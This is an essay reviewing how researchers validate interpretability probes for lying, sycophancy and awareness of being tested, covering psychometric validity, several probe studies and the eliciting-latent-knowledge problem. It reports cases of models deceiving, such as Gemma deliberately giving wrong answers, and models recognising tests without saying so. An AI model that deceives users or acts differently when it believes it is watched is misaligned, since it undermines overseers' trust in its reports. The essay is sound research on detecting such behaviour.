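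| Case | Said | Disbelieved | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A burglar tells the police he was at home | yes | yes | yes |
| An actor says on stage, "I am the king" | yes | yes | no |
| A man who phoned Ann today says, truly, that he last saw her on Monday, to hide the call | yes | no | yes |
| A family goes out and leaves the lights on to suggest that somebody is home | no | yes | yes |

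Only the burglar is lying, so a good probe should score that case above the other three. But the platitudes have exceptions. A student who denies cheating to a teacher who watched it happen is lying, even with no hope of misleading anyone. If we choose the probe that fits the platitudes best, we will prefer one that misses the student's lie to one that catches it. If we only require that what a probe flags satisfy most of the platitudes, a probe for known falsehoods also passes, because everything it flags, including the actor's line, satisfies at least two of the three. A probe for misleading remarks passes too.

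A longer list of platitudes would narrow the choice. For example, liars often change their story when the listener becomes suspicious, and they avoid confessing. But these platitudes are about people. Smith and colleagues describe a user who asks Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to build a biological weapon, and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. It said something it disbelieved, but it can hardly have meant to mislead anyone for long. Either it wasn't lying, or it lied and then admitted it. The platitudes at least make clear what is in dispute, which the label "deceptive" alone does not.

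The main weakness is that two of the three platitudes mention belief and intention, which researchers can't observe either. With an animal, researchers can usually guess what it wants, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does. Smith and colleagues point out that a language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs. In a conversation, a model also does almost nothing except talk, so researchers have little chance of catching it acting against its own words. They have more opportunities with models that carry out tasks on a computer.

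### A network of expected correlations

Psychologists had the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety, which no single observation defines. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed checking a test against everything that the theory of the trait predicts. In their example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. X might measure either proneness to anxiety or academic aspiration. It also correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much electric shocks impair thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class, career aims and values are negligible, which counts against academic aspiration.

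Psychologists call such a set of expected relations a nomological network, which Trochim's *The Nomological Network* translates as "lawful network". A correlation can also be too high, as in discriminant validation. Cronbach and Meehl would be suspicious of an intelligence test item that correlated at 0.95 with the age of schoolchildren.

This approach has an advantage over labels, because people can come to trust a measure more than the standard they first judged it by. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. They later trusted thermometers more than their own skin because the readings were more regular, giving stable melting points, for example. A deception probe could similarly start from rough human labels and later reveal errors in them.

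But Cronbach and Meehl say that when an expected correlation does not appear, the fault may lie in one of the two measures or in the theory that connects them. The method is also demanding. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have used such networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Research on models' awareness of being tested now has a network of this kind, but most of the expected correlations did not appear. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, compared six measures across 37 open models. These included how well a model can tell transcripts of tests from real conversations, how well it does so when layout no longer gives the answer away, and how well a probe separates the two kinds of prompt. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant.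 It showed that models better at recognising test transcripts changed their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed (−0.79). Recognising test transcripts did not correlate significantly with recognising tests when layout was no help (−0.18) or with the probe's performance (−0.11).

Nayan and colleagues conclude that awareness of being tested is at least three weakly related things. But with 32 to 36 models in each comparison, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be significant, so they could have missed modest ones. They also compared averages for whole models, which doesn't show whether the measures agree on individual prompts. Some of the measures may also be bad, as Cronbach and Meehl warned.

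### A direction that depends on the prompt

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found serious faults in one of the most common measures. Researchers often build a direction for awareness by subtracting the class means of prompts that announce a test and prompts that announce ordinary use. The method doesn't specify how to word these announcements. Noël wrote six of each kind, combined them in all 36 ways, and put them around identical tasks. Noël then tested how well the resulting directions separated 400 other prompts labelled as testing or deployment. A model's score was the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer.

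For four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the announcements. It was positive for 21 of the 36 combinations and negative for 15. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether awareness rises or falls with size, and both results fall within this range. Four models are very few for a correlation, but Noël split the test prompts in half and found that the slopes were reproducible. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also gave correlations of both signs.

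The directions depended on how the announcements were worded. Two directions built with the same announcements but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built with different announcements averaged 0.37. Unrelated directions in such a large space would have a similarity near zero, so the announcements have something in common. It could be the concept of a test, or just the vocabulary people use to announce one.

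Noël used a formula from the theory of psychological measurement to calculate how reliably such scores rank models:

reliability = M / (M + P/k + I/n + R/(kn))

Here M is the variance between the models' average scores, P is the variance from different prompts favouring different models, and I is the equivalent variance for sets of test items. R is the remaining variance that affects the ranking, k is the number of announcement pairs and n is the number of item sets. Psychologists often want a reliability of at least 0.80. For the Qwen2.5 models, reliability with one pair and one item set was 0.018. Because P was 13.4 times I, an unlimited number of items would raise it only to 0.021, while an unlimited number of announcement pairs would raise it to 0.541. About nine pairs would be enough to reach 0.80 if the models differed as much as published scores suggest, and the estimate from the OLMo-2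 models was ten. A study that uses one pair therefore has little basis for ranking models, however many test items it has.

The 400 test prompts are also a poor test. Those labelled as testing are multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, and the others are real users' requests. Noël could separate them with an AUROC of 0.993 using only word counts. This weakens one of Nayan and colleagues' more striking results, which used prompts from the same collection. Paraphrasing the prompts reduced one model's accuracy from 0.575 to 0.338, while a probe on activations kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They concluded that paraphrasing had disrupted the model's answers but not its representation of the difference between testing and real use. But paraphrasing probably preserves most of the difference in subject matter, which may be all the probe needed.

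Noël's findings concern this way of building and scoring directions. They leave open whether models represent being tested.

### Using the network's own inferences

A researcher could use the network's own inferences in place of the missing theory. A language model has been trained on enough text to connect the claim that it is being tested with other claims, such as that the user may not be real or that somebody will grade the answer. The researcher could push the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model begins to infer these other claims.

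This approach risks circularity because someone has to choose which conclusions count, which means writing a list of platitudes about tests. A researcher who asks the model to choose instead is assuming that the model's word "test" already expresses the right concept. A direction that merely brings up the subject of tests could also pass. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* derives its directions from contrasting prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:". Steering towards the evaluator increased talk about being tested by up to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale in Qwen3-8B and by about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. This would happen whether the direction represented awareness or the topic of evaluation.

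The same paper found almost no relation between the directions and what the models wrote without steering. It used 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, with three responses to each, and a judge model scored each response for awareness of being tested. In all six models, the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and their mutual information stayed below 0.04 nats. In four models, the highest correlation was no better than random directions achieved. But every prompt came from a test, and the judge gave at least 93.9% of each model's responses a score of 0. With so little variation to predict, even a good probe might have shown only a weak correlation.

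A model's silence about being tested is poor evidence that it is unaware of the test. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and the later Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Asking is also unreliable, because the question may prompt a thought that the model did not have before. Smith and colleagues note that a model keeping up a lie may also lie when asked about its deception.

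Donnelly and colleagues tried to get a label from the network without asking for one. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on more than 160,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained the model further to discourage it from reasoning about tests or the sign. The table shows how often the sign appeared when the system prompt identified the model as one of this family.

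| Prompts | Nothing said about testing (%) | Told that it is a test (%) | Told that it is not (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 |

They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. The four directions that came from contrasting announcements scored between 0.45 and 0.56. A method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.717 but was no better than chance on one of the four sets.

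These results could mean that the probes don't read awareness or that the sign doesn't express it. The sign had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the original model's remarks that a prompt looked like a test question, and −0.09 with its remarks that somebody was testing its intentions. Donnelly and colleagues had also built the later training data from benchmark answers that contained the sign and ordinary conversations that did not. So the sign may mostly mean "this looks like an exam", unless the prompt indicates otherwise. They also built the probes on the original model, and the later training may have changed the activations. The sign therefore can't serve as ground truth for the probes, but it can be one more measure in the network of correlations.

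### Naming the rivals

Researchers can still make progress by naming a rival concept, building data where the rival and the target call for different labels, and repeating this for the next rival. Bajwa and Poesio used this approach in their data on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In each example, a professor states a belief and the assistant replies. A probe could do well by detecting agreement rather than sycophancy, so in 29% of the examples labelled candid, the assistant agrees with a professor who is right, and a probe for agreement gets these examples wrong.

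Devbunova tested whether the usual probe tracked layout rather than awareness. She trained a second probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout, so that layout no longer predicted the label. This probe wrongly flagged 7.2% of the rewritten user requests as tests, while the usual probe had flagged nearly all of them. It also correctly flagged all the conversational test prompts.

The new probe, too, may only be recognising the kinds of things people ask about in one collection of conversations. All the prompts labelled as ordinary use, including the rewritten ones, came from that collection, and none of the test prompts did. The probe also flagged none of the 520 prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that exists only for testing models. If the concept is whether a prompt comes from a test, the probe was wrong every time, but nobody knows whether it was wrong about which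 prompts the model takes for tests.

Each new data set remains useful for later probes, but as with nuisances, nobody can tell when the list of rivals is complete.

### Two reporters that agree on every label

When people have to label a concept, a probe trained on their labels may track what the labeller would believe instead of the concept itself. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, builds a research problem around this possibility. It describes a hypothetical network, the predictor, that forecasts what security cameras will show. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. The reporter is in effect a large probe, and people train it on scenes they understand.

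Two very different reporters would fit this training perfectly. The direct translator outputs what is true according to the predictor, and the human simulator outputs what a person watching the footage would believe.

| Scene | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | yes | "there" | "there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | yes | "gone" | "gone" |
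| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake image | no | "gone" | "there" |

More labels of the same kind would not help, because the two reporters agree on all of them. If people labelled the third scene from the footage, they would write "there", and that label would train the reporter to simulate them.

A coherence test would separate the direct translator from the human simulator only if human beliefs broke the axioms, and someone fooled by the fake image can have consistent beliefs. Limiting the reporter's size would favour the direct translator if translating the predictor's state took less computation than working out what a person would think. If the predictor represents the world in unfamiliar terms, the limit could favour the human simulator instead.

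Testers could also stage the theft themselves. They would know the diamond was gone even though the footage showed it in place, so they could correctly label a scene that would fool an ordinary viewer. This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates the testers. Trusting the reporter beyond these tests means assuming that if it answers correctly for every trick people can stage, it will also answer correctly for tricks they can't.

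The footage is identical in the first and third scenes, so the human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the direct translator's answer depends on what else the predictor represents. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows by counterexample that rewarding reporters for sensitivity to the predictor's internal state would not guarantee a direct translator. Suppose the footage would leave a person 90% sure that the diamond is there. A reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers, answering "there" nine times out of ten and "gone" otherwise. Its answers would be very sensitive to the state but would contain nothing about the diamond beyond what a person could infer.

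An interchange intervention is more specific. It would copy only the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond's location, from a run where the diamond is gone into a run where it is present, and leave the representation of the footage unchanged. The direct translator should switch to "gone" every time, the human simulator should not switch, and the randomising reporter should switch only some of the time.

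To run this test, researchers have to know where the predictor represents the diamond. They might find the place using scenes they can label, but they would then have to assume that the predictor uses the same place when a thief has tampered with the camera. They also have to assume that the predictor represents the diamond separately from the footage. Training a network only to forecast footage encourages this if the difference will show up later, such as when a guard opens the vault in front of a second camera, but not if the fake is never exposed, because the diamond's real location then makes no difference to any forecast.

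Showing that the predictor uses the information is also not enough to identify the direct translator. Suppose the predictor is a language model that forecasts what a guard will write in the logbook. The entry depends on what the guard believes, so a reporter that reads the guard's beliefs would pass a causal test on the model's output, even when the vault is empty and the guard doesn't know it.
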